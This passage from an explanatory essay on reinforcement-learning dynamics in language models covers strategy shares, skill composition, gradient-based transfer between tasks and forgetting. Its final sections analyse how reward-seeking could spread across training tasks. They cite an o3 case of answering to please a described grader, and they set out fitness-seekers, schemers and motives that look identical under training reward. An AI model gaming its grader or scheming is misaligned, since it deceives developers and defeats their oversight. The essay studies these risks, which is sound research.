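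The experiment also shows that a model doesn't always get better at a strategy by using it. The forward-only version used forward reasoning on every inversion problem, but its accuracy on them stayed at 11%. In *Physics of RL*, the accuracy of such a strategy would eventually reach 100%. In practice, a strategy's accuracy can have an upper limit, or the strategy can produce too few correct answers for the model to learn from.

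### Learning to combine known steps

Some improvements don't fit easily under either heading, because the model learns to combine steps it could previously do only separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with artificial functions on strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, applying both in turn to "abc" gives "cbaa". The model first learned the individual functions and then practised combinations with reinforcement learning. It could then solve combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in training. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities. Since the functions were invented for the experiment, the model is unlikely to have memorised the combinations beforehand.

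*Select and Improve* found the opposite in a similar test. Its composition problems are chains of small problems, in which each answer is used in the next problem. When the fine-tuning examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning had no effect, even though the model could solve the parts separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

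The two results are compatible if the models differed in how often they produced a complete solution by chance. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between being able to carry out every step and ever sampling a complete solution in the available attempts. In Qu's experiments, models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve when no complete solution appeared in training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, the models produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. If a complete solution occurs once in a million attempts, a run would need about 125,000 groups of eight attempts to produce one. But the runs in *Select and Improve* had at most 256,000 attempts in total.

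What the model practises also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing generalisation, models trained on two separate skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, whereas training it on combined tasks improved those and largely preserved the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues' models practised combinations, so their success doesn't contradict these failures.

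Practicing skills separately is still useful preparation. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) fine-tuned some models on component skills and others on the same number of combined problems, then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The models that started with component skills did better at every amount of fine-tuning data tested.

### Building shortcuts

None of these studies can inspect every step a model takes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* trains a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, so a program can check each step. Each rule in the grammar replaces a string of letters with a single letter. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model has to reduce a long word to one target letter, and it is rewarded only for a correctly formatted answer that ends in that letter.

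The answer must fit within 256 tokens. The step-by-step solution just fits at the easiest of five levels, and each harder level adds a step, which puts it over the limit. Solving the harder levels therefore requires shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". The original training data contained only single steps. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems from the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO on problems from only the three easier levels, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

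The model first became better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations it began to use valid shortcuts that merge successive steps, and by about 12,500 these outnumbered the single steps. Shortcuts that carry out two independent steps at once came later. By the end of training, most of the merging shortcuts had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was building up a repertoire rather than finding new shortcuts each time.

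A model may almost never produce a complete solution even if it occasionally uses each of the parts. If a hard problem needs four shortcuts and the model uses each with probability 1%, it will solve the problem about once in 100 million attempts. But it can practise each shortcut on easier problems, and once it uses each with probability 80%, it will solve the hard problem 41% of the time. The complete solution then counts as a new strategy, but training produced it by raising the shares of rare shortcuts, much as a share equation would describe if it had one share for each shortcut instead of one for each solution.

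The reward doesn't check whether a shortcut is valid, so the model could also have learned false ones. The study compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning*, which keeps the successful answers and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. To see why GRPO does better, take a group of G answers, n of them successful, and suppose a certain move occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the normalised advantages of the answers that contain the move gives a push proportional to:

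k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut occurs in one success and six failures. The push is 1/4 − 6/12 = −1/4, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut from the one success that used it.

A small model and an artificial grammar are far from ordinary reasoning, but the researchers found a similar result when Qwen3-4B simplified Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs. After GRPO, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a type of simplification that training had never required.

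## How does training on one task change strategy shares on another?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes algebra more likely on the problem x² − y² = 45 also changes how the model answers other questions, even if training never includes them. A replicator equation for that problem leaves out this effect because it contains only the shares and rewards for that problem.

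Suppose someone asks the model how many pairs of positive integers satisfy x² + y² = 65. The answer is four: (1, 8), (4, 7) and the same pairs reversed. Both the full search and the short search, which checks only squares up to 100, find all four. Algebra fails because x² + y² doesn't factor into (x − y)(x + y). If the model starts with shares of 10% for algebra, 20% for full search and 70% for short search on this question, it is right 90% of the time. Training on x² − y² = 45 rewards algebra and penalises the short search. If the resulting preference for algebra carries over to the question about 65, the model will answer that question correctly less often.

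### Gradient overlap

The coupling that Huang and colleagues used to sort rollouts into strategies also applies to rollouts on different tasks. It is the overlap Uᵢ · Uⱼ between the gradients of two rollouts' log-probabilities. As before, an update on rollout j with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ changes the log-probability of rollout i, to first order, by:

η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

This formula also applies when i and j answer different prompts. In a shared network, the overlap between their gradients, Uᵢ · Uⱼ, is usually not zero. It would be zero if each task had its own logits, because the two gradients would then involve different parameters. Using a separate equation for each task means assuming that the overlap is zero.

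Cheng and colleagues analyse a model in which the overlap takes a simple form. Each prompt x has a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers that represents the prompt, and each strategy z has a parameter vector θ_z. The logit of strategy z on prompt x is θ_z · φ(x). Differentiating the softmax gives the overlap between strategy z on prompt x and strategy z′ on prompt x′:

[φ(x) · φ(x′)] × Σₖ (1[k = z] − π(k|x)) (1[k = z′] − π(k|x′))

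The symbol 1[k = z] equals 1 if k = z and 0 otherwise. The bracket on the left measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts, and the sum measures how similarly the two strategies respond to an update.

If the two equation problems have identical feature vectors of length 1, the overlap between algebra on one and algebra on the other is 1.23. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.7 for algebra, one rewarded algebra answer on x² − y² = 45 raises algebra's share on x² + y² = 65 from 10% to about 10.9%. It also raises full search from 20% to 20.5% and lowers the short search from 70% to 68.7%. If the feature vectors instead have a dot product of 0.5, all three changes are half as large.

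Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates in ways that would link many prompts. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the difference between each weight matrix before and after training and kept only its largest component, σuvᵀ, where σ is a number and u and v are vectors. They rescaled this component to the size of the full change and added it to the weights from before training. This recovered, on average, about 99% of the gain on reasoning tests. Recovering the gain from supervised fine-tuning took many more components.

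For an input h to the matrix, the component changes the output by σu(v · h). Every prompt therefore shifts the output along the same direction u, by an amount that depends on how well the prompt's internal representation aligns with v. This resembles the feature overlap above. However, Cai and colleagues tested how well gains on reasoning benchmarks could be reconstructed, which doesn't show how much the same component changes behaviour on unrelated tasks.

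### The transfer theorem

In Cheng and colleagues' model, one can add up the effect of a whole training run exactly. Define the feature overlap of a new prompt x′ with a training prompt xᵢ as:

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

With one training prompt, every update to θ_z is a multiple of that prompt's feature vector. A change that raises a strategy's logit by 1 on the training prompt therefore raises it by c on the new one. The log-ratio of two shares is the difference between their logits, so it also changes by c times as much on the new prompt. For several training prompts with orthogonal feature vectors, the contributions add, which gives the theorem:

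πₜ(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) × Πᵢ [πₜ(z|xᵢ) / π₀(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The calculation starts with the strategy's share on the new prompt before training. For each training prompt, this share is multiplied by the strategy's growth factor on that prompt (its current share divided by its starting share) raised to the power of the overlap. The results are then rescaled so that the shares add up to one.

Suppose training on x² − y² = 45 has moved algebra from 20% to 75%, full search from 10% to 15% and the short search from 70% to 10%, as policy gradient does on its way to 90% accuracy. The growth factors are 3.75, 1.5 and 1/7. On x² + y² = 65 the theorem gives:

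| Feature overlap | Algebra | Full search | Short search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 34.8% | 37.6% | 72% |
| 1 | 48.4% | 38.7% | 12.9% | 52% |

This training helps on a problem that needs the same methods. On x² − y² = 105, where the short search also fails, a model with the original shares of 20%, 10% and 70% would go from 30% correct to 66% with an overlap of 0.5, and to 90% with an overlap of 1. A high overlap can help or hurt, depending on whether the strategies that succeed in training also work on the new prompt.

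### When it predicts gains and when it predicts forgetting

Cheng and colleagues also work out where the shares end up if training includes a KL penalty and continues until nothing changes, in the limit of a very small penalty. Give each strategy a total score on the new prompt by adding up the overlaps with all training prompts on which that strategy is valid. Call the set of strategies with the highest score S, and let M be the set of strategies that are valid on the new prompt. The final policy uses only strategies in S, in their original proportions, so the probability of choosing a valid one is:

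π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

If none of the strategies in S is valid on the new prompt, accuracy there falls to zero and the model can no longer solve it. If all of them are valid, accuracy is one. If only some are valid, accuracy rises when valid strategies make up a larger share of S than they did of the original policy. For the question about 65, S contains algebra and full search, which started at 10% and 20%. Only full search is valid, so accuracy falls from 90% to two thirds.

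Any positive overlap leads to this same endpoint, though a smaller overlap slows the approach. With a negative overlap, the model would instead come to prefer the strategies that failed in training. Even a small difference in total score can determine S. If one strategy has a total score of 0.80 and another has 0.79, only the first survives in the limit. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the ratio of the first strategy's share to the second's would already have grown by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

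Accuracy on the question about 65 can be lower during training than at the end, because policy gradient at first widens algebra's lead over full search. When the model reaches 99% accuracy on the training question, the strategy shares are 92%, 6.5% and 1%. With an overlap of 1, the model then answers the question about 65 correctly only 23% of the time. The penalty would bring this back up to 67%, but only very late in training.

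The theorem depends on two strong simplifications. First, it assumes frozen features, so training can change which strategy the model uses on a prompt but not how it represents the prompt. In a real network, the overlaps between prompts' features would drift during a long run. Second, it assumes that the training prompts' feature vectors are orthogonal, so training prompts can never conflict with each other, and conflicts arise only on prompts outside the training set. Cheng and colleagues say the analysis extends to linearly independent vectors, but even that would require at least 48,000 dimensions for their 48,000 training problems. The network's full gradient has billions of dimensions, but the internal vectors that represent a prompt have only thousands.

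The formula for final accuracy on a new prompt also assumes that learning to carry out a strategy on the training prompts doesn't affect how well the model carries it out elsewhere. This is hard to believe, because it implies that getting better at arithmetic in one set of problems never helps with another. The theorem is best read as describing only the part of transfer that comes from choosing strategies.

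### Gains and losses outside mathematics

Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT before and after GRPO on the same mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Of their 18 benchmarks, 14 have nothing directly to do with mathematics. The table shows eight of these, as percentages. (Sampling settings differ from those of the coverage tests, so the GPQA-Diamond scores do too.)

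| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, fine-tuned | Gemma, before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
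| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's score on eight of the 14 benchmarks and lowered it on six. It raised Gemma's score on four and lowered it on ten. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks after training on identical problems. Some of these changes are less than a point, but the differences on planning and tool use are large.

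Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score further, to 30.2%, and its planning score to 72.1%. Its instruction-following score fell further, to 56.7%.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, since two models can start with different strategy preferences and represent the same prompts differently. But almost any other pattern would be consistent with it too, because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps. A better test would estimate the gradient overlap between mathematics problems and each benchmark before training, then use it to predict which scores will rise. Some of the differences also have a simpler explanation, which is that the Qwen model, unlike Gemma, had no instruction tuning and so had more to learn about how to answer a question at all. It started at 35.8% on HaluEval, which is worse than guessing because every answer is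 yes or no.

One ToolUse prompt asks for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response is a single call to a fact-finding tool. The untrained Qwen model makes that call. After training on mathematics, the model makes the same call but then makes up a continuation of the exchange and repeats the call, which the grader marks as wrong. Continuing to work after a first attempt is often useful in mathematics, so that strategy could have spread to a task where it does harm, though one example isn't enough to establish this.

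### Imitation compared with reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score on all 14 non-mathematical benchmarks and Qwen's on ten of them. A counterpart to the transfer theorem would explain why. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that leads to the right answer, while fine-tuning raises only the share of the demonstrated strategy. If the demonstration for x² − y² = 45 uses algebra, fine-tuning to convergence leaves algebra as the only strategy on that question and, with any positive overlap, on x² + y² = 65 as well. Accuracy on the second question then falls to zero. Under reinforcement learning it ends at 67%, because full search was also rewarded.

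This advantage depends on the KL penalty. Without one, algebra would eventually displace full search under reinforcement learning too.

The experiment exaggerates the contrast in other ways. The fine-tuning runs used a learning rate fifty times that of the reinforcement learning runs. Scores of exactly 0.0 on a yes-or-no test suggest that the fine-tuned models had stopped answering in a form the grader accepts, which is a different failure from losing the ability to check a fact. Gemma's larger losses may mean that demonstrations from a Qwen model suit another Qwen model better, but this evidence, too, comes from one pair of students and one teacher.

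Fine-tuning doesn't have to cause forgetting. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned competitive programming problems into stories with numerical answers and used a running program to check each step of the worked solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on this material raised its average score on general reasoning from 58.9% to 61.6% and slightly raised its scores on mathematics and programming. GRPO on the same kind of data did better on all three. How much forgetting fine-tuning causes seems to depend heavily on the demonstrations and the size of the updates.

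### From games to mathematics

Training can improve performance on tasks that look quite unlike the training data. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three text-based games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified version of poker), and a trading game. This training included no mathematics problems. After 400 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%.

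To see what had carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. These are the frequencies late in training.

| Pattern | In games | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a regularity | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues describe the first pattern as transferring almost perfectly and the second as transferring selectively. The measure of transfer, though, is how much training on the games raised each pattern's frequency in mathematics. Similar frequencies in the games and in mathematics don't show this, since many mathematics problems call for case analysis anyway. As with verification and backtracking, these frequencies aren't shares.

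The gain could simply come from learning to follow a required format and finish an answer. Base models often have trouble with both, and practice at almost any task might help. Models with more prior training gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 points for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Results on new games also support this explanation. In a dice game called Pig, the base model won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the models trained only on tic-tac-toe, only on poker and only on trading each won about 98%. Knowledge of probability can't be the main reason for that improvement, because training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no chance, helped as much as training on poker.

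Format can't explain all of the results, because they also varied with the opponent. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off even as the model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%. Self-play kept the win rate close to 50% and gave larger gains on the benchmarks. All these models trained with the same rules and output format, so something about playing a changing opponent seems to help.

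The same experiments also showed a bad strategy spreading. In many games one side has an advantage, so a player on that side earns more on average whatever it does. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each game and side. Without these baselines, the models gradually stopped reasoning before their moves, and their average output shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Their scores on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%, even though training never rewarded short answers to those questions. With the baselines, the scores rose from 40% to 47%.

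### From health advice to other behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct in one domain spreads to others. They trained two models with the same amount of computation, 95% of it on identical data. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with ordinary training data, while the other practised conversations about health and was rewarded for traits such as honesty about uncertainty and caution about irreversible risks.

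The researchers then ran 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. On impossible coding problems, which test whether a model cheats the grader, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. Its score for honesty in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general test of misaligned behaviour rose from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that could be due to chance.

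The effect also ran in the other direction. A model whose 5% covered other domains, with all health and science conversations removed, improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on conversations from all the domains, rewarding one for the beneficial traits and the other for general helpfulness. Only the trait rewards produced significant gains, on seven of ten representative evaluations. Both models saw the same prompts, so exposure to the subject matter can't account for the difference. In terms of the gradient formula, the gradients were similar at the start, but the advantages Aⱼ favoured different answers. This control used the multi-domain data, so it doesn't directly test the model trained on health alone.

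Harmful habits can spread in the same way. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.36 and its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.46. For a model that had first gone through the beneficial-trait training, the scores fell by only 0.08 and 0.07, although its medical advice still became much worse. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

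The researchers interpret these results as a change in broad traits of the model. A strategy such as "say what you can't verify" could be one such trait, because a model can use it in a medical conversation, a news summary or a lab report. But the evaluations record only scores, so they don't show which strategies gained share. The evaluations are also only loosely related. Across OpenAI models, the average correlation between two alignment evaluations was 0.107. This is clearly above zero, but a single trait would still leave most differences between evaluations unexplained.

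### Training on several kinds of task at once

Developers usually want one model that does many things. They can train it on all the tasks together, or train separate models and combine them. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *To Mix or To Merge*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then applied GRPO to each of five domains separately and to a mixture of all five. The table shows how many percentage points each run added to the fine-tuned model's score.

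| GRPO on | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | BFCL v3 (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Programming | +5.6 | +9.1 | +3.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | +11.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | +11.5 | +0.5 |
| Tool use | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +9.1 |
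| All five | +25.2 | +7.3 | +10.9 | +14.1 | +10.7 |

Training on mathematics, programming or science improved performance on the other two, and mathematics training raised the science score more than science training did. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that this science test depends more on reasoning and calculation than on knowledge.

Training on tool use raised the programming score by 7.0 points, but training on programming hardly affected the tool-use score. Gradient overlap, Uᵢ · Uⱼ, is the same in both directions, so something else must cause the asymmetry, such as different advantages, the amount of room for improvement on each test, or changes in the network over 400 steps that a first-order formula ignores. Wang and colleagues point out that none of the other domains involves calling a tool or responding to its output. If the untrained model hardly ever produces the right sequence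 of calls, a general improvement in reasoning won't show up in the score. The model trained on the mixture, which includes tool use, did better on the tool-use test than the model trained on tool use alone.

Mixed training averaged 61.2% over nine benchmarks. The best method of combining the five separate models reached 61.6% by training a single student to match them on the student's own answers. Mixed training needed only 58% as much computing time. The researchers infer from the scores that the domains interfere little with one another, but they didn't measure the gradients.

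A different test complicates that conclusion. The researchers also had each model read the full reasoning behind its own answers and judge whether they were correct. The average judging score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning. It was 82.3 when the researchers combined the weights of the five separate models, but only 58.1 in the model with mixed training. This loss did not show up on the nine benchmarks, so interference can be considerable in an ability that training does not reward.

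Merging models' weights amounts to adding up the changes from their separate training runs, and the results depended on which models were merged. The merged mathematics and programming model scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics model alone, but 60.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 65.0% for the programming model alone. In a linear model, adding two parameter changes would likewise help prompts that overlap favourably with both changes and hurt prompts on which the changes conflict.

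### How people learn which strategy to use

People also have to judge whether a strategy that worked on one problem will work on the next. In *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies*, the psychologists Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed that a person keeps one learned preference for each mental strategy. Each preference is a running total of the strategy's payoffs, as in the Erev–Roth rule, so the strategies' shares follow the replicator path on average.

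In Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, people used several clues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, and received feedback. One strategy relies on the single best clue that distinguishes the companies, and another weighs all the clues. With practice, people's judgements came to match the strategy that worked best in their version of the task. The model predicted these judgements better than the alternatives they tested, including one in which people compare new cases with remembered ones.

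If a learner has a single preference for each strategy, a success on one problem changes that preference equally for all problems. In the transfer theorem, this corresponds to a feature overlap of 1 between every pair of prompts. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) proposed instead that people use a problem's features to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, and then tend to choose the strategy with the best balance of the two. They learn these predictions from experience, so a success affects a strategy's predicted performance more on similar problems than on different ones. This is much like transfer with the logit θ_z · φ(x), except that people learn to predict performance rather than learning a logit.

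When all problems are alike, the two theories make the same prediction and both can explain how people adapt, but they differ when problems vary. Suppose that relying on the best clue gives the right answer on only half of the problems, and weighing all the clues gives the right answer on only the other half. With one preference per strategy, a person would be right half the time no matter how the preferences developed. Someone who learned to choose a strategy based on a problem's features could be right every time. Lieder and Griffiths found that people in mixed environments learn to switch strategies from one decision to the next, which their model can explain and Rieskamp and Otto's can't.

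A sorting experiment tested the same difference by having participants practise two strategies the researchers had taught them. Cocktail sort moves back and forth through a list swapping neighbours, which is quick if the list is short or nearly sorted. Merge sort combines small sorted lists into larger ones and is better for long, disordered lists. When participants could choose, they took each list's length and disorder into account, as the feature-based model predicted. These conditions favoured learning from features, since there were only two strategies and anyone could see how long a list was. A person or a language model facing an unfamiliar problem also has to discover which features matter.

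## When does training on many tasks favour a general strategy such as reward-seeking?

Factoring solves x² − y² = 45, but it doesn't help a model write a program or summarise a report. Some strategies, such as reward-seeking (reasoning about how to satisfy the grader), apply to almost any training task. A model that writes a program can work out what the user needs, or guess which tests the grader will run and write code to pass those. If guessing what the grader checks earns high reward on many tasks, and success on one task makes the model more likely to try it on others, the strategy could spread even if the model very rarely uses it at first.

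*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a simple example from a late checkpoint of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

### The behavioral selection model

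In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* to predict what will motivate AI systems. According to this model, a pattern of reasoning spreads during training if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. In the replicator equation, the pattern is a strategy, and its payoff is the reward for the behaviour it causes. The reward usually depends only on behaviour, so training can't directly favour a good reason for an action over a bad one for the same action.

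Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could each lead to nearly the best-rewarded behaviour:

- A *fitness-seeker* aims for reward, or for being selected and deployed, as an end in itself.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain influence that it can use for that goal later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass, that together happen to earn high reward.

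Since all three are about equally fit, the model doesn't predict which one will emerge. That depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, which include how simple a motive is. A single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations than a narrow motive. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should seek reward for now. Training never requires that step, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of these effects.

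One of the model's authors has since clarified that it leaves out reflection, through which an AI system might change its aims by thinking about them. Reflection could be the main source of the system's motives. Systems that can remember and communicate might also pick up motives from one another during deployment, much as people do from their culture. An equation for strategies' shares during training wouldn't capture either process.

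### Equal rewards, different motives

Geodesic's earlier toy model of equally rewarded actions extends to motives. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, each motive has one probability of completing the task in training and another in new situations. A softmax sets each motive's share. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one usually fails in new situations. A third, ineffective motive usually fails in both.

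Suppose, for simplicity, that the aligned motive starts with a 20% share and always succeeds, the misaligned motive starts with 10% and always succeeds in training but never afterwards, and the ineffective motive starts with 70% and always fails. These shares and training rewards are the same as in the equation problem, so policy gradient widens the ratio between the aligned and misaligned motives in the same way. When training success reaches 99%, the aligned motive has a 92% share and the misaligned motive has 6.5%, so the model succeeds 92% of the time in new situations. If these two motives swap starting shares, the model succeeds only 6.5% of the time. The training curve is identical in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell the two models apart.

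Two motives may rarely produce the rewarded behaviour with exactly the same reliability. Geodesic points out that a model with a scheming motive has some chance of defecting during training. It would therefore produce the rewarded behaviour slightly less reliably than a model with an honest motive, and training might favour the honest motive even if it started out much rarer.

### What happens when there are many tasks

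In the single-task model from *Physics of RL*, a rare strategy has to spread before the common one catches up in skill. The post's main idea is that training on more tasks can change which strategy wins. It uses the term *local skill* for skill without reward-seeking, because such skill comes from heuristics that may work on only one task. For example, learning to fix a certain kind of database error may not help with geometry.

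The *transfer coefficient* c is the fraction of an update on one task that carries over to another. With N identical tasks, each one gets the full effect of its own updates and c times the effect of the updates on each of the other N − 1. The learnability α therefore becomes:

α × [1 + (N − 1)c]

If c = 0.1 and N = 101, the factor is 11. A skill that doesn't transfer has a factor of 1, however many tasks there are. If the habit of reasoning about graders transfers this much and local skill doesn't transfer, training on 101 tasks has the same effect as making the habit 11 times as learnable on a single task.

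Only the ratio between learnabilities matters here, because the post assumes that training continues until nothing changes any more. Splitting a fixed amount of training among more tasks would slow all the learning equally. The effect therefore comes from the variety of the tasks rather than from additional training.

Skill at reward-seeking can also transfer between tasks. A model that learns to infer hidden tests in one programming task may get better at inferring them in others. As calculated earlier, a strategy with a 1% share and no initial advantage would need a learning advantage of more than 99 to 1 on a single task, which is far-fetched. But if skill at reward-seeking has a transfer coefficient of 0.1 and local skill has none, training on 982 equally learnable tasks produces that advantage.

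### The critical number of tasks

*Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking prevails. The relation between critical diversity and the starting share is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in the starting share multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor.

Solving the race from the single-task model again shows where this line comes from. Suppose reward-seeking attempts always succeed 90% of the time, other attempts succeed 30% of the time at first, and the share of reward-seeking attempts and the local skill are equally learnable. Reward-seeking has a transfer coefficient of 0.1, and local skill does not transfer between tasks. The table shows how many tasks are needed for reward-seeking to reach a share of one half before local skill catches up.

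| Starting share | Tasks needed, gradient ascent on logits | Tasks needed, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 12 |
| 1% | 280 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 2,800 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 28,000 | 99 |

Under gradient ascent, a strategy that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many tasks, so the line is nearly straight. Under the replicator equation, making a strategy ten times rarer adds 29 tasks, so the curve flattens out. This difference has the same origin as the extra factor of pᵢ in softmax policy gradient. It is large enough that any forecast about reward-seeking would depend on which equation applies.

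The result also depends heavily on local skill not transferring. Suppose local skill has a transfer coefficient of 0.01. With 101 tasks, its learnability doubles, so the habit's relative advantage is 5.5 instead of 11. With more tasks, that advantage approaches 10 but never exceeds it. Under gradient ascent, a habit with a starting share of 1% needs an advantage of about 29, so no number of tasks would be enough. The assumption that local skill doesn't transfer may be the weakest point of the argument, since the mathematics training described earlier improved scores in programming and science.

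The post also simulates tasks that differ from one another. Each task has a position in an abstract space, and transfer between two tasks weakens with distance. Learnabilities, starting shares and starting skills vary at random. The simulations used up to 10,000 tasks in three different arrangements, one of them in 100 dimensions. More tasks again favoured reward-seeking, provided that it raised reward on average and transferred no worse than local skill. (With identical tasks, equal transfer would not be enough, because it leaves the ratio of learnabilities unchanged.)

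The slope of the critical number against the starting share was similar in all three arrangements, and the post does not explain why. The absolute numbers mean little, because the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make the critical numbers match at one starting share. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the simulation code. None of these calculations or simulations involved training a language model, so the critical numbers are predictions of a toy model.

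### Objections to the many-task model

One objection readers raised in the discussion below *Physics of RL* was that its model leaves out the effort that extra reasoning takes. Accounting for that effort could favour reward-seeking, because a single habit that works everywhere might be easier to learn than thousands of local skills. But if reward-seeking works only in combination with local skill, the AI being trained might do better to put all its effort into the local skill.

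Some programming tasks are like this, because guessing the hidden tests doesn't remove the need to write working code. Suppose reasoning about the grader turns a fifth of would-be failures into successes. It adds 14 points to the success rate when local skill is 30%, but only 2 points when local skill is 90%. If a penalty for long answers lowers its reward by 2 points, the reasoning becomes more common on hard tasks and less common on tasks where local skill is above 90%. Transfer would spread the losses as well as the gains, so a model that had mastered most of its tasks could stop reasoning about the grader on all of them. The post explicitly ignores such penalties.

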